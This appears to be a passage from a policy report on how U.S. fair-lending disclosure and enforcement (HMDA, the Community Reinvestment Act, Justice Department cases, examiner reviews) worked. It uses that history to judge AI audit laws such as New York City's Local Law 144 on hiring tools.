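The bank made 3 per cent of its 2,000 loans in the poorer tracts, while other lenders in the county made 12 per cent of theirs there. To match them, the bank would have had to make 240 loans there, 180 more than it did. It can't easily reply that nobody there wants a mortgage, because its competitors found borrowers, although some of their loans may have been expensive.

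The application data also suggest that the coalition should ask for a branch, more loan officers and local advertising before it asks the bank to relax its lending standards. If the bank had approved 80 per cent of the 90 applications, it would have made 72 loans, only 12 more than it did. The other 168 missing loans were never made because so few people applied.

If the average loan is $150,000, 240 loans a year come to $36 million, or $180 million over five years. The bank might promise to lend that amount if the coalition drops its objection. Newspapers would report a $180 million agreement, but only $135 million of it would be new lending, because the bank was already lending $9 million a year in those tracts. Borrowers would also have to repay the loans, so the agreement would cost the bank far less than $180 million.

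The bank may sign even if it expects to win, because delay is expensive. If the merger would save $60 million a year, a four-month delay costs $20 million. If the bank loses an average of $3,000 on each of the 900 extra loans, the agreement costs it $2.7 million. The same calculation holds when the coalition's evidence is poor, so even a weak challenge gives the coalition some bargaining power.

Groups can use later years' HMDA data to check whether the bank keeps its promise. But they lose much of their bargaining power once the merger is complete, at least until the bank next applies to expand.

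### Few refusals and many agreements

The Federal Reserve first refused a merger on CRA grounds in 1989, twelve years after the act passed, when it turned down Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank. The Transparency Policy Project writes that the decision shook the banking industry. Regulators refused applications more often after 1991, according to Fishbein and Essene, but the total remained small. In the years after 1988, community groups protested on CRA grounds against only 1 or 2 per cent of the applications to the Federal Reserve.

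NCRC counted more than 3,000 consecutive Federal Reserve approvals between 2006 and 2017, with no refusals of a publicly announced application. Banks withdrew almost 500 other applications, some probably because officials had privately warned them that they would be refused, and others because the deal fell through. Depending on how many withdrawals followed such warnings, the effective refusal rate was anywhere from zero to about one in seven. Outsiders cannot tell how many did, so a law that makes approvals depend on audits should require the agency to publish the reasons for withdrawals.

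Agreements were much more common than refusals. *Testimony of Jesse Van Tol, CEO, National Community Reinvestment Coalition* (2019), given to Congress, reports that NCRC had negotiated agreements worth over $90 billion since 2016, with banks including KeyBank and Fifth Third. That figure is a total of promises, and NCRC has an interest in making it look impressive. A more informative figure would be how much the same banks were lending to the same neighbourhoods before the agreements.

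Banks and groups also had to guess how much a poor record would count against an application. The government's auditor, GAO, examined how the Federal Reserve had handled community reinvestment in six large mergers. In the full title of its report, *Federal Reserve Board* (1999), GAO wrote that the merger process "needs guidelines" on the subject.

### Whether disclosure changed lending

Supporters of HMDA point to the rise in lending to minority borrowers after the application-level data came out in 1991. The timing fits, but much else changed in those years. A wave of mergers gave banks more reason to worry about their CRA records. The Justice Department began suing banks and savings associations over discriminatory mortgage lending in 1992, and in 1993 regulators started rewriting the CRA rules to put more weight on actual lending. Subprime lending also grew quickly, so some of the new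 loans were bad.

To separate these causes, researchers can compare banks with independent mortgage companies, which had to report under HMDA but had no CRA duty. This comparison may show the effect of the CRA, but it can't isolate the effect of disclosure. If, for example, the share of loans going to minority borrowers rose by six percentage points at banks and by four at mortgage companies in the same tracts, the CRA might explain the extra two points. Disclosure, fear of prosecution and easier credit could each explain the four points common to both. To isolate disclosure, a researcher would need similar lenders that did not report, and the lenders exempt from HMDA were mostly too small or too rural to be comparable.

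The evidence from before 1989 is rougher. HMDA totals had been public since 1976 and the CRA had been law since 1977, yet the gap that Dedman found in Atlanta's bank lending was still widening in the mid-1980s. One city can't settle the matter, but published totals and a rarely used power to refuse mergers were not enough to stop the gap from widening there.

The Transparency Policy Project credits the improvement of the 1990s to a combination of disclosure, the CRA, and community organisations that had learned to read the data and bargain with banks. That seems the most plausible explanation. The Project also reports that bankers came to accept that the requirements were less burdensome than they had expected.

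### Unsound loans and payments to activists

Alan Greenspan warned in 1975 that publishing the location of loans would invite pressure to make unsound ones. The CRA made that objection stronger, since a regulator could now delay a merger. The Act requires only lending that is consistent with a bank's safety, so a bank may refuse people who can't repay. But a bank that stands to lose $5 million for every month of delay might make some bad loans to get its merger approved sooner.

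The CRA can't be the main explanation for bad lending by companies it did not cover. Independent mortgage companies were heavily over-represented among the lenders that the Federal Reserve flagged for racial gaps in loan prices in 2004, but that finding concerns prices rather than defaults, and it doesn't rule out bad lending by banks. Economists still disagree about whether CRA examinations led banks to make riskier loans. HMDA data can't settle the question because they don't show whether borrowers repaid. An audit law could avoid this gap by requiring deployers to record later results, such as whether a tenant paid the rent.

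The second complaint is that banks buy off their critics. Agreements can include grants to community organisations, and a group that can delay a merger has an opportunity to ask for one. Federal "sunshine" rules already require banks and groups to disclose some of these agreements. In summarising their 2026 proposal, the OCC and FDIC wrote that they did not want grants "diverted to activist causes" (quoted in Sweet, 2026, *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend*).

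In the proposal's milder example, a bank received credit for a grant to an organisation that counselled low-income home buyers and provided health care to homeless people. The organisation spent about 25 per cent of the money on internal expenses. That may be too much overhead, but the grant wasn't a payment for dropping a protest. An AI audit law could address the conflict of interest directly by barring anyone who objects to a deployer's application from receiving money under the settlement.

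### The July 2026 proposal

OCC and FDIC's *Agencies Issue Joint Proposal Amending the Community Reinvestment Act Rules* (2026) announced the proposed changes on 31 July. The agencies had joined the Federal Reserve in adopting a much larger revision in 2023, but banking trade associations sued and a federal court in Texas blocked it before it took effect. The Federal Reserve did not join the new proposal and, according to Law360's *Fed Nears CRA Rule Repeal As FDIC, OCC Exit 5th Circ. Fight*, is working separately to undo the 2023 rules.

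The largest change is in which tests apply to which banks. The numbers below cover the roughly 3,577 banks that the two agencies supervise under the CRA.

| Tests | Banks that face them now | Banks that would face them |
|---|---|---|
| Lending only | Assets under $412 million (about 2,040 banks) | Under $1 billion (about 2,850) |
| Lending and community development | $412 million to $1.649 billion (about 1,060) | $1 billion to $10 billion (about 640) |
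| Lending, investment and service | Over $1.649 billion (about 480) | Over $10 billion (86) |

The agencies argue that the old limits have not kept up with bank growth and the new ones would roughly restore the proportions of 1995. The 86 largest banks would still hold about 85 per cent of the industry's assets. As with HMDA's exemptions, national coverage would stay high, but a rural county might have no bank that faces the full tests. Banks with $10 billion or less in assets would no longer have to report data on small-business, farm and community development loans under the CRA.

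Under the CRA proposal, examiners would stop counting deposit services, such as low-cost accounts. A grant would count only if it paid for a local project, and a large bank would get no credit if the recipient spent more than 15 per cent of it on overheads. Sanneh (2026), in *CRA proposal may strain banks' relationships with nonprofits*, reported that banks could respond by limiting their grants. Van Tol told Sweet that he expected this funding to drop significantly in rural areas, though his organisation represents groups that often receive it.

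The agencies are also asking the Texas court to enter a judgment against them that would bar their future rules from assessing a bank's retail lending outside the areas where it takes deposits. NCRC's *The Proposed 2026 CRA Rollbacks* objects that this would bind later administrations. Under such a judgment, if a bank lent online across the country from one office, examiners would focus mainly on the area around that office. An AI audit law tied to a deployer's premises would similarly miss the system's effects on people elsewhere.

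None of this removes the link to mergers, which is in the statute, but other changes would weaken challenges. A separate FDIC proposal would let the agency approve takeovers of very small banks with no public comment period, so residents could not object before approval. Richardson, Mitchell and Flynn (2026), in *Without a Comment Period, FDIC's Rapid Review Track for De Minimis Mergers*, count 530 banks small enough to qualify, with 901 branches. If all those branches closed, 112 counties would lose at least 30 per cent of their bank branches, though the researchers describe this as a worst case, not a forecast.

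House Democrats asked for more time to study the CRA proposal, which runs to more than 400 pages, according to Sanneh's *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite* (2026). The published comment deadline was 13 October. Five days later, *The CRA Needs True Modernization. It Doesn't Need to Be Weakened* (2026), a Banker & Tradesman opinion article by opponents of the changes, still described them as proposed. The 1995 rules remain in force until the agencies adopt a final rule.

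### What an AI deployer needs from the public

Merger applications gave groups bargaining power because a bank wanted a public agency's approval soon and could not get it until the agency had reviewed the bank's record. Most employers and landlords never ask a regulator for permission to expand, though some of them, or their vendors, need other things from public bodies.

| What the firm needs | When a public body could ask for an audit | Who would escape |
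|---|---|---|
| A government contract | Before signing and at each renewal | Firms that sell nothing to government |
| A licence, for example to lend | When the firm applies or renews | Most employers, who need no licence to hire |
| Approval of insurance prices | When the insurer files new prices | Everyone except insurers |
| Approval of a merger | When the firm applies | Firms that never merge |

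Contracts are probably the best of these methods for reaching vendors. A city that buys a CV-ranking tool can attach conditions to the purchase, as Chicago did to its deposits. If the vendor also sells the tool to 500 private employers, the city could require an audit that covers all those customers. The contract would need to define the product carefully, or the vendor could have a special version audited for the city and leave everyone else with the old one.

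The contract also has to be worth enough to justify the audit. A vendor won't pay for a $100,000 audit to keep a $50,000 contract, but it might if twenty cities adopted the same condition and accepted the same audit. Employers who build their own tools and sell nothing to government face no obvious equivalent of merger approval, so a law would have to require the audit directly and penalise employers who skip it.

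Where public approval is required, the history of the Community Reinvestment Act suggests that the agency should publish the audit before it invites objections, so that objectors can argue from the same figures. It should also decide by a fixed date, so that objectors with a weak case can't win a settlement just by causing delay. Contract renewals have an advantage over mergers because they happen regularly. A city that renews every three years can check whether the vendor kept its last promise before signing again.

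## Examinations, prosecutions and the legal rule behind the numbers

A community group that objects to a merger can win a promise of more loans, but it can't find out whether the bank broke the law. That requires the right to inspect the bank's files and a legal rule to judge them by. Federal regulators had both before Congress passed HMDA, but for years they rarely used them.

### Suing the regulators

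After 1968, William Taylor, a former staff director of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, wanted federal agencies to enforce the existing laws against housing discrimination and did not think the country needed more. Nash's *The Origins of Fair Lending Litigation* traces his campaign through his files. In March 1971 Taylor's new organisation, the Center for National Policy Review, petitioned four agencies to adopt rules against discriminatory lending. Together, the agencies regulated the lenders behind about 80 per cent of home finance. Five years later only the Federal Home Loan Bank Board had done anything significant.

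In April 1976 the National Urban League and other civil rights organisations sued all four agencies. They asked the court to make the agencies collect applicants' race and sex, search the data for discrimination and train examiners to follow up. Judge Gerhard Gesell was sceptical that a court could supervise such a broad reform, and he dismissed eight of the thirteen plaintiffs because they had not shown they had been harmed. The suit also annoyed officials who might have helped. The FDIC's chairman told his staff to postpone meetings with the groups while the agencies coordinated their defence.

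But three of the agencies settled the suit, the Bank Board in March 1977, the FDIC in May and the OCC in November. All three agreed to collect data on mortgage applicants' race and sex, analyse it by computer, appoint civil rights specialists, and punish discrimination as seriously as other breaches of banking law. The FDIC's proposed rule even covered people who asked about a loan and never applied. The Federal Reserve did not settle, and Gesell dismissed the claim against it in May 1978.

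Collecting the data was easier than finding discrimination in it. In October 1979 the plaintiffs' lawyers were still complaining about delays to the FDIC's analysis system. In December 1980 they told the OCC that its systems "do not seem to be finding patterns or instances of disparate treatment". The lawyers suspected that the agencies were not using the data well, though national banks may have been treating everyone fairly.

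Nash writes that the agencies dropped their monitoring programmes in 1981, when the settlements expired and the Reagan administration took office, while Fishbein and Essene say the agencies phased out their databases after 1989. The two accounts probably describe different agencies. Taylor recalled that the FDIC and the OCC had stopped monitoring, but the Bank Board must have continued, because the refusal rates Dedman published in 1989 came from its monitoring system. The Board therefore had years of applications sorted by race before the government brought its first major case.

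### Decatur Federal, from data to settlement

By September 1989, little more than a year after Dedman's first articles on Atlanta, the Justice Department had begun reviewing lenders there. Three years later it sued Decatur Federal, one of the largest mortgage lenders in Atlanta, in its first "pattern or practice" case against a mortgage lender. Such a suit alleges that a firm discriminates as part of its regular conduct. The department announced the suit and its settlement on the same day (Department of Justice, 1992). By then the Fair Housing Act was 24 years old, and lenders had been publishing HMDA data for 16 years.

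The HMDA data gave investigators a place to start. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint*, 97 per cent of Decatur Federal's home loans in the Atlanta region in each year from 1988 to 1990 were in majority-white census tracts. The lender could have replied, truthfully, that few Black people applied, since they made only 6 per cent of its applications between 1985 and 1990.

The department therefore looked at why so few had applied. It alleged that in 1979 the lender had drawn its CRA lending area along railway lines that historically separated Black and white neighbourhoods, excluding more than 76 per cent of Fulton County's Black residents. The lender had opened one branch when the surrounding neighbourhood was 3 per cent Black and closed it when the neighbourhood was 85 per cent Black. Its sales staff were nearly all white and mainly called on white-owned estate agencies.

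Black people who did apply were much more likely to be refused. The 1988 figures come from the lender's reports to its regulator, and the later ones from its own loan-tracking system.

| Year | Black applicants | Refused | White applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 101 | 43% | 1,809 | 14% |
| 1989 | 194 | 38% | 2,436 | 9% |
| 1990 | 326 | 26% | 2,404 | 10% |

Investigators then analysed more than 4,000 loan files and found that race still affected decisions after they controlled for income, debts, credit history and other factors. The department also alleged that staff had helped white applicants fix weak applications but had not consistently done the same for Black applicants. The Boston study could not detect this kind of coaching.

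Decatur Federal agreed to pay $1 million to 48 Black applicants it had refused since January 1988. That is about $20,800 each, and the total was less than 1 per cent of the lender's net worth. Based on the table, the lender refused about 200 Black applicants in three years and would have refused about 64 at the white refusal rates, a difference of roughly 136. The figure of 48 came from a negotiated settlement, so it isn't an estimate of how many people the lender discriminated against, but it shows that far fewer people can be compensated than the published gap in refusal rates would suggest.

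The other terms dealt with the stages at which the lender had allegedly lost or refused Black customers. The Department of Justice's *Consent Decree* required a second underwriter to review every initial refusal, and refusal letters had to name someone the applicant could call. The lender had to extend its lending area to the whole county, open an office in the county's mostly Black south, and buy a set amount of advertising in Black newspapers and on Black radio stations. Its sales staff earned a percentage of each loan, which gave them little reason to seek small ones, so the decree also required higher commissions, bonuses or similar incentives for loans of $50,000 or less.

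Under the decree, an independent organisation would send Black and white testers posing as customers, and for three years the lender would report to the department on its lending. The decree stayed in force until March 1999, according to Nash's case summary, *United States v. Decatur Federal Savings & Loan Association* (2008).

Decatur Federal denied every allegation, and because it settled, no court tested the statistics. But the department now had a method it could use again. In August 1994 it sued Chevy Chase Federal Savings Bank, near Washington, alleging that the bank had expanded in mostly white areas while deliberately avoiding Black ones. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises the case in *U.S. v. Chevy Chase Federal Savings Bank*.

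### From a statistical flag to a referral

Bank examiners now usually start with HMDA data. They look for lenders whose refusal rates or prices differ between groups by more than chance would explain, then ask those lenders for information missing from the data. Before 2018, this included credit scores. If a gap remains, they compare individual files.

Suppose a lender's guideline is that an applicant's debts should not exceed 43 per cent of income. The lender refused a Black applicant at 44 per cent but approved white applicants at 45, 46 and 47 per cent. It may point out that two of the white applicants had large savings. If the third had no such advantage, the examiner has evidence of disparate treatment, though she should look for more examples in case this one was a mistake. Chernin, Oka and Oswald argue in *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025) that examiners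 still need to review files by hand to confirm what the statistics suggest.

A bank regulator must refer a lender to the Justice Department if it has reason to believe that the lender has a pattern or practice of denying or discouraging applications in violation of ECOA. The first large test of this system came with the pricing data introduced in 2004. The Federal Reserve flagged about 260 lenders from the first year's data, and GAO's *Fair Lending* (2009) puts the usual number at about 200 a year. Between 2005 and 2009, regulators referred more than 100 lenders to the department. These referrals included other problems, such as discrimination by marital status, so they do not show how many of the 260 flagged lenders were discriminating.

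Federal enforcement agencies settled only eight fair lending cases in the same period. Officials told GAO that many flags were false alarms because HMDA did not then include credit scores. They also had trouble recruiting and keeping staff, and ECOA gave them only two years to bring a case. By July 2007, the Justice Department had completed and closed two of its investigations based on pricing data and had others under way, according to a department official quoted in Inman (2007).

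The number of referrals also depended heavily on which agency supervised the lender. Over four years, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision made nearly all of them, while the OCC, which supervises national banks, made one and the credit union regulator made none. NCRC counted 27 referrals in 2007, 15 of them from the FDIC. It seems very unlikely that national banks accounted for only one case in four years, though they may have discriminated less than other banks. GAO found that each regulator analysed HMDA data in its own way, so a lender that one agency flagged might have passed another's screen. If several agencies are to examine AI deployers, they should use the same screening test and publish how many firms each flags and refers.

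Independent mortgage companies were flagged in the data more often than banks, but no federal agency routinely examined them the way bank regulators examined banks. The Justice Department, the housing department and the Federal Trade Commission could investigate them. The Justice Department has since used the data to find cases without waiting for a referral, according to lawyers cited in *DOJ Self-Referring Redlining Investigations, Attorneys Say* (Manas, 2022).

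### What lenders do because examiners are coming

A count of cases misses lenders that change their behaviour before an examiner arrives. Black and colleagues also asked the 35 people they interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* why lenders test for discrimination, and most pointed to regulators. A lawyer at one institution said the institution spent more time worrying about regulators than about lawsuits "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". The lawyer said it looked for fairer models, and documented the search, mostly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

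All the interviewees who worked at regulated institutions described a team responsible for fair lending. Their firms generally followed a routine like this:

1. Rate each model by how directly it affects customers. A model that sets prices or approves loans gets the closest attention.
2. Review its inputs for protected characteristics and obvious proxies.
3. For the riskiest models, measure the gap in outcomes between groups.
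4. If the gap is large by the firm's own standard, look for a less discriminatory alternative.
5. Write a report for the regulator that explains any gap the firm has decided to keep.

Settlements with other lenders also helped these teams persuade their companies. One lawyer recalled colleagues using each new settlement to argue that their own company had to "raise the bar". By contrast, an interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular testing there and thought insurers would do it only if the law required it. Another interviewee said that testing without a legal duty could create legal risk.

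Examiners were much better at getting lenders to test their models than at getting them to act on the results. Regulators had set no standard for how large a gap between groups was acceptable, and one engineer had rarely seen two institutions test the same way. Business managers could therefore keep rejecting fairer models that were only slightly less accurate, and many firms kept removing one input at a time even when their own engineers thought the method was too weak.

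The vagueness did let firms use better methods. One firm used a newer technique that an engineer found far more effective than removing inputs, and that a detailed rule might have prohibited. But another firm often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change. A law could avoid both problems by requiring a minimum test and a minimum search for alternatives, while letting firms use other methods that perform at least as well.

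The interviews are good evidence of how people who do this work experience it, but weaker evidence of how common or effective it is. Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people, often through their own contacts, and chose those with experience of testing for discrimination, so it isn't surprising that the interviewees worked at firms with testing teams. The researchers interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, and people in compliance may exaggerate how carefully their employers follow the law. The study also did not compare lending at frequently examined firms with lending at similar firms that were examined less often or not at all.

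### Whether lawsuits change lending

The numerical evidence about lawsuits is better. In *Enforcing Fair Lending*, Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026) studied 39 cases brought since the early 1990s, 28 of them by the federal government. They compared mortgage refusals in the four years before and after each suit, at the sued lender and at others in the same area, after accounting for income and loan size.

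Before the suits, the gap between Black and white refusal rates was about 12 percentage points at lenders that were later sued, compared with 9 points elsewhere. Afterwards, the gap fell by 3.9 points at the sued lenders relative to the others. The refusal rate for Black applicants also fell by about one point at other lenders in places where a lender had been sued, which suggests that a lawsuit can serve as a warning to competitors.

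Some of the improvement might have happened without the suits. The gap at the sued lenders was unusually wide in the year before the suit, and two or three years earlier they had done no worse than their competitors. If the government tends to sue after a bad year, the next few years will usually look better. But the gap kept narrowing and ended well below its usual level, which is harder to explain as a recovery from a bad year. The data also lacked credit scores, though that would distort the result only if the difference in scores between Black and white applicants changed at the sued lenders around the time of the suit.

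These results do not contradict the interviews, since only four of the 39 cases were private class actions. Private suits usually depend on a claimant who happens to have good evidence. Robert Laufman, the claimant in the 1976 Ohio case that first held redlining illegal, was a white civil rights lawyer who was already suing estate agents. He took notes when a lender's vice-president phoned to explain why it had refused him a mortgage. The vice-president said that the neighbourhood was "not under control" and named other neighbourhoods he considered bad, all of them Black or racially mixed. Few loan officers explain a refusal so frankly, and applicants refused by a credit model will not get such an explanation.

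### Why a gap needs a legal rule

Suppose a lender makes no mortgages under $100,000, and this rules out 30 per cent of its Black applicants and 10 per cent of its white ones. HMDA data might reveal the gap, and an examiner could trace it to the $100,000 minimum, but whether she can act on it depends on the law.

If the law forbids only disparate treatment, the lender complies as long as it applies the minimum to everyone and did not adopt it to keep Black borrowers out. If the law also covers disparate impact, the lender must show that the minimum meets a legitimate business need. It might say that small loans cost as much to process as large ones. The examiner can then ask whether the lender could cover that cost in a less harmful way, such as charging a modest fee.

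The difference is greater for software. A model that has no information about race and applies one formula to everyone will usually satisfy a ban on disparate treatment, even if its results differ widely by race. An auditor might prove that 16 Black applicants would have received loans if the model had not used postcodes, and the lender could still reply that it chose postcodes to predict defaults. Without a disparate impact rule, the auditor would have to find out what the lender intended.

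### The 2026 change to Regulation B

A CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the regulation still forbids disparate treatment, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a proxy for race.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants so that it covers only words and images. A lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement by itself. Much of the case against Decatur Federal concerned such choices. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

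The bureau's argument is mainly about ECOA's wording. The law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under other civil rights laws partly because those laws also refer to the effects of an action, and the bureau finds no such language in ECOA. The administration also objects to the doctrine more generally. An executive order issued before the rule suggested that disparate impact liability is unconstitutional, on the theory that it pushes firms to consider race to avoid being sued.

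Opponents reply that courts have consistently read ECOA to cover disparate impact, as Black and colleagues point out. The old regulation also said that Congress had intended an "effects test", citing the law's legislative history. Judges hearing the challenge to the new rule need not defer to the bureau, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. But ECOA protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes it down, so lenders may face little risk for what they do while the case continues.

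The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and other credit unrelated to housing. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages and rentals under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. The housing department has proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact rule, but it can't overturn that decision. Cooley warns lenders that state laws may still make them liable. A national lender might therefore keep testing its credit-card model because of the law in a few states, while a lender that operates only in other states could stop.

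### Examinations that depend on who is in office

Cooley reports that the OCC has also removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. Before the new rule, the CFPB had said in a memo that it would not pursue redlining or bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". A statistical flag could still give an examiner reason to read files, but Black and colleagues conclude that the memo essentially ended disparate impact cases, because they depend on statistics.

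Enforcement has collapsed like this before. Two agencies abandoned their monitoring in 1981. Maury and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ballew and Pears, which found that fair lending actions by the CFPB and the Justice Department fell by 99 per cent after the change of administration in 2017. Banks, especially those that had faced enforcement before, then charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher interest rates relative to other borrowers.

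An audit law could set a minimum number of examinations a year instead of only permitting them, and could require regulators to publish how many they complete. Bank examinations are confidential, which helps lenders speak candidly but makes it hard for the public to notice when regulators stop doing them. Publishing totals would not reveal anything about a particular bank. State regulators and private claimants should also be able to enforce the law, so that enforcement doesn't depend entirely on one agency.

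### Which AI deployers have an examiner

Unlike bank supervision, enforcement of American employment law depends largely on complaints. A worker who suspects discrimination complains to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates and either sues the employer or gives the worker permission to sue. Black and colleagues describe the agency as almost completely reactive. This approach works poorly for hiring software because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

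Federal contractors were an important exception until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that let the Labor Department review their hiring by race and sex without a complaint.

| Who uses or supplies the system | Who can inspect it routinely for discrimination | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or credit union | Its federal regulator, and the CFPB if it has more than $10 billion in assets | A guarantee that they will |
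| Independent mortgage company | The CFPB and state regulators | The same guarantee |
| Other non-bank lender | The CFPB in some markets, and some state regulators | Consistent coverage |
| Private employer | No federal agency, in general | An examiner |
| Landlord | No federal agency, in general | An examiner |
| Vendor of credit scores | Bank regulators can reach some companies that serve banks | A direct fair lending duty on the vendor |
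| Vendor of hiring or tenant-screening software | No federal agency, in general | An examiner and a duty to supply records |

In housing, the federal housing department can open an investigation without a complaint, and the Justice Department can sue a landlord over a pattern of discrimination. Both powers are useful once someone suspects a problem. But landlords don't publish anything like HMDA data, so officials have no such data to help them choose which tenant-screening scores to investigate.

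Congress could give the housing department and the EEOC the power to inspect vendors as well as deployers. Inspecting every landlord and employer would be impossible, but one inspection of a large screening company could cover decisions about tenants in thousands of buildings. The agencies would also need far more staff who can test software than they have needed to handle individual complaints. Until they have both, a tenant-screening company could report a wide racial gap every year, and no federal examiner would have a duty to find out why.

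## How present AI audit laws have worked

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also handles matters such as hidden hotel fees and delivery workers' pay, is responsible for enforcing the law.

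### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, software meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

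The law applies if an employer bases 40 per cent of its decision on a software-generated CV score, 30 per cent on an interview and 30 per cent on a work sample. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, the law no longer applies, even though the software and the candidates are the same.

The employer must hire the auditor, who cannot have a financial stake in the company or the result. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool only gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then calculates each group's adverse impact ratio, which the law calls an "impact ratio". The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor does not have to test for age or disability, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

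The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The notice must explain how to request another method of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree.

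Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. An employer with one violation a day would owe at most $547,500 a year. If each applicant counted as a violation, an employer that screened 200 people in a day could owe $300,000 for that day.

These penalties are for failing to audit, publish or notify. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.4 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. A profile of the law by the City of New York (2025) lists among the law's limitations that companies are "not required to take action when bias is found". Other discrimination laws still apply, so an audit that finds bias could help a rejected candidate sue.

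### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
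| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent privately to applicants. The sample was also mostly large internship providers and firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff.

The audits were hard to find even where they existed. Some were in website footers and others in lists of careers questions, among privacy notices and diversity reports. Less than a third of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. The researchers emailed the employers to check for mistakes, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

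That last employer complied by giving up the software. Its applicants may be better or worse off, depending on how fairly its recruiters, who don't have to be audited, judge them.

### Why a missing audit was not a breach

An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of the law or because it has an audit and is hiding the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the absence of a posted audit whether an employer has complied, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

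The researchers could not calculate a compliance rate because they had no way to find out how many of the 267 employers advertising in New York used tools that the law covered. Fourteen of the employers, or 5 per cent, posted audits. The compliance rate would be 70 per cent if only 20 employers used covered tools, but 7 per cent if 200 did.

Whether Local Law 144 applies depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, which the employer knows best and can change. HMDA avoids most of this difficulty because a lender's duty to report depends on its assets, offices and number of loans. A regulator can check those facts without asking how the lender makes decisions.

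Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that produces a score or ranking from candidates' data, however the employer says it uses the result. This would include some tools that hardly affect decisions, but every employer with the same software would have the same duty. A milder change would be to make employers who claim an exemption file a short statement naming the tool and explaining the claim, so the city would at least know which employers and tools to check.

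Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio below 0.8 could attract a federal investigation or a lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fine. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Its reason is unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

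The published figures fit this account. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that threshold. The auditors were giving impressions, not survey results, but if they are even roughly right, the public has been seeing the better results.

### What the published audits measured

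*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, makes the published results look less favourable. It covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be reconciled with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, so one low ratio would put an audit in the 53 per cent while barely changing the share of all ratios that were low.

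A good ratio may also say little about the employer that publishes it. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and from different jobs. Pooling helps when one employer has too few applicants for a reliable test, but it can also hide a gap. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass a bias audit while still discriminating by race and role. Pooling different jobs is one way that could happen, as in this invented example:

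| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio for the less successful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled audit shows perfect equality even though the tool steers Black applicants towards warehouse jobs and away from office jobs. In 62 per cent of the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the data came from.

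The rule for scoring tools has a different weakness, because it compares how often each group scores above the median, and few employers interview everyone who does. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score in the top half. The published ratio is 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 14 of them are men, an audit at that cut-off would give a ratio of 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

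An auditor who lacks enough real data can use "test data" instead, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. The law gives little guidance on what this data should be. One auditor gave random scores to invented applicants, which will produce similar results for every group regardless of how the tool treats real people.

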